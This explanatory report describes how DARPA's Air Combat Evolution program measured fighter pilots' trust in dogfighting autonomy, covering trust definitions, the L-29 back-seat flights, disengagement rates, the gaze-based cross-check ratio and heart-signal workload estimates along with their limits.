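# Measuring Pilots' Trust in Autonomy in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution Program

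## What was the Air Combat Evolution program, and what is trust in autonomy?

Air Combat Evolution (ACE) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense. DARPA announced it in May 2019. Companies and university laboratories wrote software that could fly a fighter aircraft through a dogfight, while other researchers tried to measure how much pilots trusted that software. The software that chooses the aircraft's maneuvers is called the autonomy, or the agent.

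*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) defines a dogfight as a close-range aerial battle between fighter aircraft. It is more formally called within-visual-range combat, because the opponents are near enough to see each other. Each pilot turns, climbs and dives to reach a firing position before the other, and the advantage can shift in seconds. At longer ranges, pilots fire missiles at aircraft they may detect only through sensors.

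### Why DARPA chose the dogfight

In *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), DARPA explained that it expected dogfights to be rare in future wars and wanted to automate them mostly to give pilots confidence that software could handle a demanding fight. New fighter pilots learn dogfighting soon after they can take off, navigate and land because, according to DARPA, it is a "crucible" in which they refine both performance and trust. The software was to follow the same syllabus, starting with basic maneuvers against a single opponent.

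Dogfights were also a practical choice because they have a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the physical limits of the aircraft restrict what either side can do. The measurable outcome helps research on trust because experimenters need an independent record of how well the autonomy fought to judge whether a pilot trusts it too much.

DARPA wanted pilots to go from flying one aircraft to managing a battle. Its program page, *ACE*, describes a hierarchy in which the human sets the overall strategy, picks targets and chooses weapons, while the autonomy handles the details of maneuvering. The pilot might direct several uncrewed aircraft this way from a jet that is itself fighting under software control. This was part of a larger DARPA concept, "mosaic warfare", in which commanders combine crewed aircraft with many cheaper uncrewed ones and replace aircraft as they lose them.

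Patrick Highland, an Air Force officer who studied pilots' trust for a doctorate at the University of Iowa, says in Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat* that the pilot becomes a "fighter manager". He also says that a pilot who switches on the autonomy is putting his or her life in the hands of an algorithm. A pilot who watches every turn the aircraft makes has little attention left for the wider battle, so handing over the flying gains almost nothing unless the pilot is willing to look away. The program's experiments copied this division of labor by giving pilots a battle-management task during the dogfight.

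### The premise and the four aims

ACE started from the premise that military cultures tend to distrust complex autonomy, however well it performs. The June 2019 solicitation, summarized in HigherGov's *Air Combat Evolution (ACE)* (2019), contrasts the physics-based automation that operators generally trust with the more complex collaboration that future teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft would need. An autopilot that holds a heading is a fair example of physics-based automation. Its job is narrow, and a pilot can tell at once whether it is working. Software that chooses its own tactics against a maneuvering enemy is harder to judge, because a strange-looking turn may be a mistake or a good idea.

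Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer and former F-16 pilot who managed the program in its first years, took the same view. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations*, he expected machines to take a key role in combat eventually, once pilots had learned to trust the algorithms. This is a plausible judgment from an experienced officer, but it isn't a survey of pilots, and it doesn't show how much of their distrust was cultural and how much was a sensible response to software that nobody had yet flown in combat.

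Javorsek later gave a more quantitative reason for studying trust in the briefing slides *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022). He said that any developer of autonomous vehicles has to solve both performance, which is whether the machine can do its job, and trust, which is whether people expect it to. Makers of self-driving cars work on both by driving long distances with a person ready to take over. They track miles per disengagement, the average distance a car goes before the software gives up control or the human takes it. Javorsek cited an estimate that it would take 275 million miles to prove a self-driving car at least as trustworthy as a human driver. The car industry had thousands of vehicles for this testing, while for air combat he counted one suitable aircraft, with ACE due to add two more, and "very few" flight hours.

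If those figures are roughly right, the Air Force could not simply keep flying until everyone felt comfortable. It had to learn more from each flight, for example by recording the pilot's reactions. The car industry's measure is also flawed because a nervous driver who grabs the wheel early lowers the miles per disengagement, even if the software would have handled the situation. The same problem applies to pilots and aircraft.

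DARPA aimed to measure, calibrate, increase and predict pilots' trust in autonomy. SoarTech, the Michigan-founded software company that won the contract for this work, planned to estimate a pilot's trust from physiological data and the pilot's interactions with the system. To calibrate trust, it would compare that estimate with what the autonomy could do and try to make the two match. Predicting trust presumably means forecasting how a pilot will regard the autonomy in a given situation, though DARPA doesn't define the term in its short public description.

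Increasing trust and calibrating it can conflict, because calibration means lowering the trust of a pilot who already trusts the autonomy too much. Glenn Taylor of SoarTech noted in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (2022) that a display must sometimes prompt its user to trust the system less. DARPA's statements at times emphasized increasing trust instead. When DARPA (2020) announced a round of contracts, Tim Grayson, who directed the office that ran ACE, said that the program was ultimately about a protocol for "teaching humans to trust autonomy". The two aims are compatible if pilots start out with too little trust, which is the program's premise, but that premise needs checking for each pilot and each version of the software.

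Too much trust was also a policy concern. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* reported at the program's launch that US military leaders often cited a 2012 doctrine that favored having a human "on the loop" for lethal decisions, meaning a person who supervises the machine and can step in. That person provides little protection if they trust the machine so much that they stop checking it.

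### Who did what

DARPA divided the program into four technical areas and had contractors in all of them by November 2020:

- Technical area 1 was the autonomy itself, and Boeing, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems and physicsAI wrote algorithms for aircraft fighting alone and in pairs.
- Technical area 2 was trust, and SoarTech developed ways to model and measure it, along with new cockpit displays.
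- Technical area 3 was scale, and Dynetics and Lockheed Martin built data sets and models to test whether the algorithms would still work in larger battles with many aircraft.
- Technical area 4 was the full-size aircraft, which the aerospace company Calspan was to supply by modifying L-39 jet trainers.

The plan was to hold a preliminary contest between algorithms, the AlphaDogfight Trials, and then move from simulation to small uncrewed aircraft and finally to full-size jets. Javorsek said at the launch that the scenarios would become harder and more realistic only after pilots were confident in the software's handling of simple, predictable behavior. Trust research was still an official purpose in 2022, when DARPA sought aircraft for the second and third phases. Its notice, *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) Full-Scale Aircraft TA-4*, required the aircraft to support both trust research and autonomous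 maneuvering.

SoarTech led the trust work in the first phase under the project name ACE-TRUST, short for Trust and Reliability in User-System Teaming. Its original partners were the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, the United Technologies Research Center, and the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust* (2021), a later article from the trade publisher Halldale, lists Raytheon instead of the research center. United Technologies and Raytheon merged in 2020, so this may well be the same partner under a new name.

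The Iowa laboratory operates two-seat L-29 jet trainers and fitted their cockpits with sensors that record a pilot's physiological responses. Its director, the engineering professor Thomas Schnell, wrote the main scientific paper on the flights with Highland and two researchers from Collins Aerospace. The paper, *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022), reported on nine pilots. The US Air Force Test Pilot School, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, supported the trust measurements, and Air Force test pilots flew in the L-29s. In *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), DARPA wrote cautiously that the sensors gave researchers "clues" as to whether a pilot was trusting the autonomy.

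The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) described itself as the experiment integration team, coordinating between DARPA and nine contractors. It also served as technical advisor on how to assess trust.

### What the researchers meant by trust

SoarTech took its definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a widely used review of research on people and automation. The review defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation involving uncertainty and vulnerability. A dogfight involves both, because the pilot cannot know what the autonomy will do next and is aboard the aircraft when it acts.

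Lee and See define trust as an attitude. Other researchers define it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone else's actions, and some treat it as the behavior itself. Lee and See treat these as separate steps in a sequence. A person's beliefs about the automation, perhaps formed by watching it work, shape their trust in it. Trust inclines the person to intend to rely on the automation, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. In ACE, a pilot relies on the autonomy by leaving it in control instead of taking over.

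Under Lee and See's definition, leaving the autonomy switched on is only evidence that a pilot trusts it, and sometimes poor evidence, whereas a behavioral definition would count it as trust itself. They write that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do. For example, someone may trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

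Suppose a pilot is assigning targets to three uncrewed aircraft when the autonomy rolls the jet into a steep turn that the pilot thinks is a mistake. Taking the controls would mean dropping the assignment, working out where the opponent has gone, and recovering from a turn the pilot didn't start. The pilot judges this riskier than leaving the autonomy in control, so keeps assigning targets and hopes the turn works out. A recording of the flight would show the pilot relying on the autonomy without interruption and working on the other task, as a pilot who trusted it completely would, even though this pilot does not trust it at all.

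For simplicity, Lee and See treat reliance as a choice between engaging and disengaging, but they acknowledge that it is often more gradual. For example, a pilot can leave the autonomy in control and still look up every few seconds to check on it.

### Too much trust and too little

Trustworthiness is how well the autonomy performs in a given situation. Taylor's definition also allows for perceived trustworthiness, but that is hard to separate from the pilot's trust, so the term is clearer if it covers only actual performance. Calibrated trust is trust that matches trustworthiness.

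Lee and See give examples of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. This is overtrust, or relying on automation when one should not. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit, which is undertrust, or failing to rely on automation when one should. Strictly, Lee and See use "overtrust" and "distrust" only for the mistaken attitudes and call the resulting behavior "misuse" and "disuse". People who work on autonomy often use "overtrust" and "distrust" for both the attitudes and the behavior, which is convenient as long as one remembers the example of the pilot in the steep turn.

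How does one decide when a pilot "should" rely on the autonomy? Taylor's slides borrow a rule from a 2020 study by Okamura and Yamada that uses three probabilities. $P_{auto}$ is the chance that the autonomy succeeds at a task, $P_{man}$ is the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand, and $P_{trust}$ is the pilot's own estimate of $P_{auto}$. The two errors are then:

$$\text{overtrust: } P_{trust} > P_{man} > P_{auto}$$

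$$\text{undertrust: } P_{trust} < P_{man} < P_{auto}$$

Suppose the autonomy wins 60 percent of fights from a certain starting position and the pilot would win 70 percent by hand, but the pilot believes the autonomy wins 80 percent. The pilot hands over control and should not have, which is overtrust. If the pilot would win only 50 percent by hand, the belief about the autonomy is just as wrong, and Lee and See would still say that trust exceeds capability. But under the rule this is no longer an error, because handing over control is now the right decision.

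The rule fits ACE imperfectly because it compares the pilot and the autonomy on one task, and the ACE pilot had two. A pilot who is slightly better than the autonomy at dogfighting may still be right to leave it in control if the rest of the battle needs attention. Applying the rule also requires a measure of the pilot's actual skill, which pilots may misjudge as easily as they misjudge the software.

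Lee and See also call for resolution, which means that trust should rise and fall with the automation's capability. For example, autonomy might fight well when it starts behind its opponent but badly when its opponent starts behind it. A pilot who trusts it moderately in both positions might look well calibrated on average, but would trust it too little in the first position and too much in the second.

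## What did pilots do while the autonomy flew?

The pilots whose trust ACE set out to measure rode in the back seat of a small jet trainer, the L-29 Delfin. From there they managed a wider battle while the jet fought an opponent at close range. A safety pilot sat in front. To the pilot in the back, software appeared to be flying the jet.

### A flight from the back seat

Highland and colleagues built their experiment from nine short combat scenarios, or vignettes. Their evaluation pilots monitored the agent fighting the dogfight and did the battle-management task, which the paper calls the mission manager task.

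When a vignette began, the agent generated control inputs for a maneuver, such as a roll or a turn, and the safety pilot carried them out. The evaluation pilot hadn't chosen the maneuver or touched the controls, but had to judge whether it was sensible while also doing a battle-management task. At any moment the evaluation pilot could look up to check on the fight, carry on with the task, or take over. The researchers tracked the pilot's eyes, estimated workload, and scored the battle-management task, and they checked these measurements against conventional subjective measures of trust.

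By February 2021, the laboratory had fitted its two old L-29 jets with radar simulators and displays that copied relevant functions of the F/A-18, a US Navy fighter, at a small fraction of the F/A-18's operating cost (University of Iowa Technology Institute, 2021). By 2024 the L-29s also had large touchscreens and a helmet-tracking system called Rhino Pointing, which students at the Test Pilot School tried out, according to The Aviationist's *Two Highly Modified L-29 Jets Deploy to Edwards AFB* (2024).

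SoarTech designed a more specialized display for the same situation, which Taylor shows in detail. It ran in a virtual-reality headset on the ground, so it illustrates what a pilot in this role might need to see rather than what the L-29's screens showed. Speed, altitude and heading stayed in view when the pilot's head turned. A box marked the opponent, and the display gave its range, aspect (the angle from which the pilot was seeing it) and closure (how fast the gap was shrinking). Symbols at the edge marked aircraft outside the field of view, with a filled triangle for hostile, an empty triangle for unknown and a filled half circle for friendly. SoarTech also added cues meant to raise or lower the pilot's trust.

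A ring in the middle of this display was orange when the autonomy had control and green when the pilot did. The color mattered because a pilot who has been assigning targets for the last 20 seconds can lose track of who is flying, and it would be dangerous to think the autonomy has control when it doesn't.

Researchers needed an experimental version of battle management that they could score during a short fight. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes a later experiment, partly funded by ACE, in which pilots did non-flying tasks directly related to the combat scenario. Because of that connection, a pilot who stopped managing the battle to check on the autonomy gave up something that mattered to the mission. A crossword would keep a pilot's eyes inside the cockpit just as well, but the pilot could abandon it without losing anything.

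### The dual operational task

DARPA formally set out this design in February 2022 in solicitation HR001122S0015, announced in the notice *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) Full-Scale Aircraft TA-4*. The solicitation defines a dual operational task, in which the pilot has two "equally important but mutually exclusive tasks", the dogfight and battle management. The solicitation was for F-16s, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *DARPA to outfit F-16D jet fighter with artificial intelligence* (2022), but the L-29 flights, which DARPA had first described about a year earlier, already had the same two tasks.

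A pilot can't watch the fight outside the canopy and the battle-management task inside the cockpit at the same time, so checking on the autonomy takes time away from managing the battle. Javorsek explained in Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* that the researchers were tracking where the pilot's head and eyes pointed. They could then compare how much time the pilot spent looking out of the window to check on the autonomy with how much went to battle management.

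The tasks also have to be equally important, or researchers can learn little about trust from the comparison. If battle management were unimportant, pilots would watch the dogfight because they had nothing else worth doing. If it mattered far more than the dogfight, they might stay focused on it even while expecting the autonomy to lose.

Suppose two pilots go through the same 60-second fight, and both accept that the tasks matter equally. One looks outside for a total of 10 seconds and spends 50 on battle management, while the other looks outside for 35 and spends 25 on battle management. The second pilot gave up management time to watch the autonomy, and a natural explanation is that this pilot thought it more likely to need correcting. The program's cross-check ratio is based on this reasoning.

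The inference is much weaker when the fights differ, because some moments of a dogfight demand more attention than others however good the software is. Thompson's (2022) master's thesis at Iowa, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, examined how workload changes over the phases of a fight while an autonomous pilot is in control. The candidate causes included the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, the number of tasks in the cockpit, and the information on display. A pilot who looks up as the opponent gets close may be reacting to the distance rather than doubting the autonomy. Comparing pilots at the same phase of the same fight would reduce this problem.

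In a real jet the tasks aren't perfectly exclusive either. A pilot looking down at a screen still feels the aircraft roll and the weight of a hard turn, and so can monitor the autonomy a little without looking up. An eye tracker would count all of that time as attention to battle management. Pilots also may not fully follow the instruction to treat the tasks as "equally important." Losing a simulated fight or mismanaging a simulated battle is harmless, but flying into another aircraft would be fatal, so even a pilot who takes the instruction seriously has a reason to look outside that is unrelated to winning.

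### How the pilot could take over

Taylor describes the aircraft as "nominally controlled by autonomy" during the dogfight, with a pilot who can take over at any time. On many fighters, the pilot switches off an autopilot with a paddle switch, a small lever on the control stick. People who work on ACE call switching off the autonomy "paddling off", or disengagement. A pilot can do it instantly, without looking or letting go of the stick, so its timing shows fairly accurately when the pilot decided to stop relying on the autonomy.

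Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that DARPA asked for a "paddle off/on disconnect" and separate overrides for the safety pilot on the F-16s it wanted in 2022. The "on" presumably means that the pilot could also return control to the autonomy. This is useful for studying trust, because a pilot who takes over for three seconds and then hands the jet back has made a different judgment from one who flies the rest of the fight by hand.

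In the early L-29 flights, the safety pilot moved the controls by following the agent's commands, so disengagement in effect meant that the safety pilot stopped following them. Javorsek said the program was recording time per disengagement, as an equivalent to the car industry's miles per disengagement, and called it a major metric. For that number to reflect the evaluation pilot's trust, researchers have to leave out times when the safety pilot ended the maneuver, for example because the jet was getting too low.

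### Who was really flying?

DARPA was open about the arrangement. Aerospace Testing International wrote that the safety pilot "executes flight control inputs generated by an AI", so that it appears to the person in the back seat that the AI is flying. The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* gave the same account in March 2021.

This resembles the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person secretly plays the part of a machine. Car researchers use the method to study how people react to automated vehicles that don't exist yet. For example, a hidden driver may steer a car that looks driverless while researchers watch what pedestrians do.

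The hidden driver in that example also decides when to brake and turn, so the pedestrians are reacting to human judgment that they take for a machine's. In the L-29, an algorithm chose the maneuvers and the safety pilot only carried them out, so the evaluation pilot experienced any bad turn the agent chose. The flights were therefore only partly a Wizard of Oz study, and they provide better evidence about trust in the agent's tactics than a full one would.

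Flights in which a safety pilot carries out the software's commands are weaker evidence about trust in how the software handles an aircraft. The safety pilot follows commands with a slight delay and probably smooths out abrupt ones. The safety pilot would also refuse a command that endangered the jet, so the evaluation pilot would never see the software's worst mistakes.

It is also unclear how secret the safety pilot's role was, because neither news account mentions what the evaluation pilots heard about it before takeoff. They knew that someone was sitting in front of them, and anyone who flew after March 2021 could have read about the arrangement in the press. A writer who rode in one of the jets for the University of Iowa (2026) described the stick and rudder pedals moving. That movement probably wouldn't have revealed the safety pilot's role, since a pilot in the back seat can't easily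 tell whether a computer or another pilot is moving the stick.

DARPA had good reasons to begin this way. Javorsek said in 2021 that earlier algorithms had often failed when moved from simulation to the real world, because some had come to depend on quirks of the simulator. According to Edwards Air Force Base, flight testers had historically prohibited machine learning because of its high risk and the lack of independent control. ACE's agents didn't control a full-size jet until December 2022, when they flew the X-62A, a modified F-16. Having a person carry out the commands let the researchers start studying pilots in real flight more than a year and a half earlier.

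In the X-62A, the front-seat pilot ran the tests while the safety pilot sat in the back and kept track of the wider situation, program manager Ryan Hefron told Popular Science in *Why DARPA put AI at the controls of a fighter jet*. The software controlled the aircraft and the safety pilot could independently disengage it, whereas in the L-29 the autonomy could do nothing to the aircraft without the safety pilot's cooperation.

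Researchers kept using simulated control even after software could fly a real aircraft. Smith and Schnell describe their agents as "simulated to be in control of the aircraft" during live combat maneuvers. This makes sense for an experiment about the pilot, because researchers can study attention and trust without first proving that each new agent is safe to fly.

### L-29 or L-39?

The trust flights used the L-29, according to DARPA and the Corridor Business Journal, which dates test flights for the program to March 2021. Many accounts of ACE instead name the L-39 Albatros. The two are easy to confuse because both are two-seat jet trainers from the same Czechoslovak manufacturer, and both were part of the program. Calspan (2020) planned to modify up to four L-39s, and news reports in 2021 described the L-29 trust flights and the L-39 conversion a few paragraphs apart.

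Later work again combined L-29s and L-39s. In 2024, Lockheed Martin tested AI-controlled L-29s that took orders from a human battle manager in an L-39, according to the Operator Performance Laboratory (2024). Two of the laboratory's jets also spent 30 days at Edwards that year, partly for Have Fortitude, a Test Pilot School project on trust in autonomy that collected data for ACE. An Air Force photo caption in Edwards Air Force Base's *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner* identifies the jets as L-29s.

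| Flights | Aircraft | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ACE trust flights at the University of Iowa | L-29 | DARPA |
| Dogfights planned in 2021 for the program's third phase | L-39 | The War Zone |
| First flights of ACE agents in a full-size jet, December 2022 | X-62A (modified F-16) | DARPA |
| Have Fortitude, 2024 | L-29 | The Aviationist |
| Lockheed Martin tests, 2024 | L-29s under AI control, L-39 for the battle manager | Operator Performance Laboratory |

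The aircraft type matters because Calspan was converting the L-39 so that software could move its controls. A reader who thinks the trust flights used the L-39 will assume that pilots were reacting to direct computer control, when in the early flights a person was moving the stick. But knowing that a flight used an L-29 isn't enough to tell who was flying. The War Zone reported that in Lockheed Martin's 2024 tests, the AI sent its commands straight to the L-29s' autopilots.

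## Which signals were recorded, and how were they read as trust?

Trust is an attitude that sensors cannot record directly, so the researchers recorded things that should change with it. Highland and colleagues proposed three indicators for the L-29 flights: disengagements of the autonomy, the cross-check ratio, and mental workload estimated in real time. They also scored the battle-management task. Taylor gave a similar list for SoarTech's work and added skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats.

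### Disengagements

A disengagement happens at a definite moment, which makes it the easiest of these signals to record. The calculation is a simple division:

$$\text{time per disengagement} = \frac{\text{time with the autonomy in control}}{\text{number of disengagements}}$$

A hypothetical pilot who spends nine minutes under the autonomy's control and takes over three times has a time per disengagement of three minutes. A longer time is read as more trust, on the assumption that a pilot who expects the autonomy to perform well enough will leave it in control for longer.

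In his 2022 slides, Javorsek proposed measuring hours per disengagement, an idea he borrowed from the car industry's miles per disengagement. Time suits a dogfight better than distance because two jets can circle for minutes over the same few miles. He proposed the measure for a much larger effort, in which the Air Force would turn full squadrons of crewed aircraft into test beds and fly them for thousands of hours.

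The comparison with cars breaks down in a few places. A disengagement requires both an alarming moment and a person who responds to it, so the rate is a product of two things:

$$\frac{\text{disengagements}}{\text{hour}} = \frac{\text{alarming moments}}{\text{hour}} \times \text{share of them at which the pilot takes over}$$

One agent might make an alarming maneuver every two minutes, with a pilot who takes over in half of those cases. A better agent might make one every four minutes, with a pilot who takes over every time. Both pairs would average one disengagement every four minutes, although the first pilot is much more tolerant. This is less of a problem for a car company, which mainly wants to know whether its software is improving and can train its test drivers to take over under similar conditions. ACE was meant to study the pilot, and the disengagement rate alone can't show whether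 the pilot or the software has changed.

Air combat also produces very few disengagements. According to Javorsek's slides, Waymo, the self-driving car company, had driven 20 million miles on public roads by January 2020. By comparison, the L-29 experiment contained 81 short fights if each of its nine pilots flew all nine vignettes. A fight that ends after a minute without a disengagement shows only that the pilot was willing to wait at least a minute.

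Test pilots never had to use the safety switch during the X-62A's dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, so time per disengagement can't be calculated for those fights without dividing by zero. A statistical rule of thumb can still put a limit on the rate. If disengagements happen at a steady average rate and none occurs in $T$ hours, one can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about $3/T$ per hour. Ten hours without a disengagement would still be compatible with about one every three hours and 20 minutes.

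The same rule explains the 275 million miles that Javorsek quoted for self-driving cars. The United States has about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, and three divided by that rate is roughly 275 million miles. The estimate therefore applies to fatal crashes. Disengagements are far more common, so measuring their rate takes much less driving. Even so, ACE had too few flight hours to rely on rare events.

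Javorsek also cited a warning from the RAND Corporation's 2016 report that miles alone are not enough to build trust, which also requires the operator's engagement. A pilot who never touches the paddle switch may still be watching the autonomy anxiously. To detect that anxiety, the researchers needed signals that vary from second to second.

### Gaze and the cross-check ratio

The Operator Performance Laboratory's *CATS in a Nutshell* (2020) describes the Cognitive Assessment Tool Set (CATS), the Iowa laboratory's equipment for collecting physiological signals. The pilot wears sensors that can record breathing, skin conductance, and heart, muscle and brain activity. Their wires run through a hole in the flight suit to an amplifier and a computer in the pilot's vest, each about the size of a pack of cigarettes. The equipment doesn't tether the pilot to the aircraft, so it doesn't get in the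 way of an emergency exit.

The L-29 tracks the pilot's gaze with an eye tracker and an F-35 helmet fitted with a head tracker. The aircraft also sends CATS data on its motion, the movements of the controls and the pilot's button presses. CATS timestamps all the data and sorts it into one database, so a researcher can look up where the pilot was looking when the jet began to roll and what the pilot's heart did over the next few seconds.

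Head direction is a rough guide to attention, because a pilot can glance up without moving the helmet much. An eye tracker is more precise, but one mounted on the helmet measures only eye direction relative to the head. Software has to combine that with head direction to find the pilot's line of sight. It can then total the time the pilot spends looking at each region, such as the view outside or the task display.

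Highland and colleagues call the resulting measure the "human cross-check ratio of autonomy". Pilots use "cross-check" for the habit of scanning from one instrument to the next to make sure that the aircraft is doing what it should. Here the thing to check is the autonomy. In its simplest form, the comparison that Javorsek described is:

$$\text{cross-check ratio} = \frac{\text{time looking outside}}{\text{time looking at the battle-management task}}$$

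A higher ratio suggests less trust if the fights are comparable. Javorsek's description would also fit a slightly different calculation, which divides the time outside by the length of the whole fight. The choice matters, as an invented example of two pilots in a 60-second engagement shows.

| | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Looking outside | 18 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Looking at the task display | 36 seconds | 24 seconds |
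| Looking elsewhere | 6 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Outside ÷ task display | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Outside ÷ whole engagement | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Dividing by task time makes Pilot B look less trusting, while dividing by the whole engagement makes the two pilots look the same. The right choice depends on what Pilot B was doing during the 18 seconds counted as looking elsewhere. If Pilot B was reading the altitude and airspeed to check that the autonomy was flying safely, those seconds were also spent checking, and dividing by task time is more accurate. If the eye tracker had lost Pilot B's eyes, those seconds don't show where Pilot B was looking, and neither ratio is reliable.

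To follow trust in real time, researchers have to recalculate the ratio over a short moving window, such as the last 10 seconds. If a pilot watches a close pass for all 10 seconds, the first ratio can't be calculated because it divides by time spent on the task, which is zero. The share of total time doesn't have this problem. A longer window makes the problem less likely but is slower to show changes.

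Totals also don't show the pattern of looking. Pilot A's 18 seconds might be nine quick glances, as one would expect from routine checks, or one long stare at a maneuver that went wrong. The laboratory uses the entropy of head movement, which is roughly how unpredictable the movement is, as a sign of fatigue, situation awareness and focus of attention. This measure may help here, but an experimenter would still have to work out which patterns go with trust.

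### Workload from the heartbeat

Workload was read as a sign of trust because supervising the autonomy takes effort. A pilot who distrusts it has to follow the fight, predict the next maneuver and stay ready to take over, while also doing the battle-management task. Trust lets the pilot drop most of that supervision, so if the fight and the task stay the same, lower workload should mean more trust.

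The laboratory can estimate a pilot's workload from how smoothly the pilot moves the controls, but this is little use when an evaluation pilot isn't flying. It says this smoothness is strongly related to stress and overload. In *Deterministically Nonlinear Dynamical Classification of Cognitive Workload*, Engler, Schnell and Walwanis (2013) considered brain sensors too obtrusive for long sessions and found that they usually need a separate model for each person. Their method, developed at the Iowa laboratory, uses heart signals instead.

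Researchers have long estimated workload from heart rate variability, the small differences in time between one beat and the next. Variability tends to fall when a person is working hard. Engler and colleagues wanted to use the whole electrocardiogram (ECG), the electrical signal that the heart produces as it beats, because two heartbeats can arrive at the same interval and still have different shapes. Their method has four steps:

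1. Turn the signal into a path. Take the voltage at one moment together with the voltages a short, fixed delay apart, for example $(x_t, x_{t+8}, x_{t+16})$, where $t$ counts samples. These three numbers are the coordinates of a point in space. As time passes the point moves, and because heartbeats repeat, it traces similar loops again and again.
2. Lay a grid over the space and record only which cell the point is in. One example in the paper uses a grid of 30 by 30 cells. This discards tiny differences between loops that would otherwise make them hard to compare.
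3. Count how often the point moves from each cell to each other cell, and divide by the total number of moves. The method also adjusts for whether nearby paths are spreading apart or coming together. The result is a large table of probabilities, which the paper calls an ergodic transition matrix.
4. Compare this table with tables from earlier recordings of people doing tasks of known difficulty. The new recording gets the workload rating of the group whose tables it most resembles.

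To get a running estimate, the software keeps only the latest stretch of ECG and repeats the comparison as new heartbeats come in.

Engler and colleagues tried this on five people at a desk. On each of three days, the participants did four versions of a NASA computer test that combines monitoring gauges, managing resources and tracking a target with a joystick. They rated their workload on the Bedford scale, a 1-to-10 scale designed for aircrew. Using the first day's recordings as a reference, the method identified the correct version of the task for 19 of 20 recordings on the second day and 18 of 20 on the third. Guessing would have identified about five each day. The errors were between versions with similar workload ratings.

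This is impressive for a single sensor, but the test was small. The method almost always distinguished the two easiest versions, even though their average workload ratings were nearly the same (3.6 and 3.8), so it may have been picking up something other than effort. Each person did the four versions in the same order every day. If a recording's closest matches tended to be the same person's recordings from the first day, the method might have been detecting how far into the session the person was.

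The ratings also differed a lot between people. One participant gave the hardest version a 4, the same score that another gave the easiest. The method reports the group's average for the matching task, so it would have given the first person a workload of 6.6, which is a reasonable estimate of the task's demands but a poor one of how hard that person found it. Since all five people had supplied reference recordings, the test couldn't show how well the method works on someone new.

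The laboratory still listed these matrices among the CATS functions in 2020, shortly before the L-29 trust flights. It may well have improved the method by then, so the desk results indicate how the workload estimate works but don't measure its accuracy in flight.

### What hard turns do to the heart

In flight, unlike at a desk, the heart has to cope with acceleration. A hard turn presses the pilot into the seat with several times the force of gravity (several G). Blood drains toward the legs, and the heart beats faster to keep enough of it flowing to the brain. Fighter pilots also tense their legs and abdomen and breathe in a special pattern to avoid passing out. The tensed muscles produce electrical activity that can contaminate an ECG.

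The U.S. Army's *Monitoring Army Aviators In-Flight* reports heart measurements from pilots in training flights that included inverted flight, stalls and an aerobatic maneuver called a Cuban eight. As G-forces rose, average heart rate variability fell significantly and the pattern of heartbeats became more irregular. The Army researchers took this as a sign of more stress and mental workload. That may be partly right, since the maneuvers with the highest G-forces are often the most demanding. But the body's response to acceleration would also lower variability, even without any mental workload.

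This is a serious problem for ACE because when the autonomy pulls into a hard turn, the evaluation pilot's heart speeds up whether or not the pilot trusts it. The pilot may also look outside at the same moment because something important is happening there. Workload and the cross-check ratio would then rise together, and an analyst could easily mistake the two increases for independent signs of distrust.

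To account for acceleration, researchers can compare two pilots' heart signals during turns of equal force, or one pilot's heart signals during equal turns by two different agents. CATS makes this possible by recording heart signals and aircraft motion on the same clock. Researchers could also collect the reference recordings in flight, so that the method has a baseline for an easy task at 4 G. Neither approach is as good as using a signal that acceleration doesn't affect, but both are better than applying a model based on desk recordings to a dogfight. Thompson's thesis, which compared workload across phases of the fight, addressed a closely related problem.

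### The battle-management score

The score on the battle-management task is an indirect sign of trust, because a pilot who trusts the autonomy should have more attention left for the task and do better at it. An experimenter can calculate the score from the pilot's button presses by counting correct decisions and timing them.

Some pilots are better at managing a battle than others, so the useful measure is how far a pilot falls below his or her own normal score. For example, a hypothetical pilot might get 90 percent of decisions right in level flight and 72 percent while one agent flies a dogfight, a drop of 18 points. If the same pilot drops only 5 points while another agent flies a similar fight, the second agent probably demanded less attention.

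The score is most useful as a check on the gaze data, because a pilot can look at the task display while worrying about the last turn. Missed targets and slow responses would suggest that the pilot was not concentrating on the task.

### What driving research had already found

Several of these ideas came from research on automated cars. Highland and colleagues cite a 2016 study of drivers' gaze by Hergeth and colleagues and a 2019 study by Walker and colleagues that added skin conductance.

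*Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the two earlier studies. Hergeth's team found that drivers who reported more trust monitored the automation less often. Walker's team found that drivers who trusted the system more paid more attention to a secondary task, checked the road less and had lower skin conductance. Combining gaze with skin conductance predicted trust better than either alone. ACE's dual operational task has much the same structure, except that pilots monitor a dogfight instead of the road.

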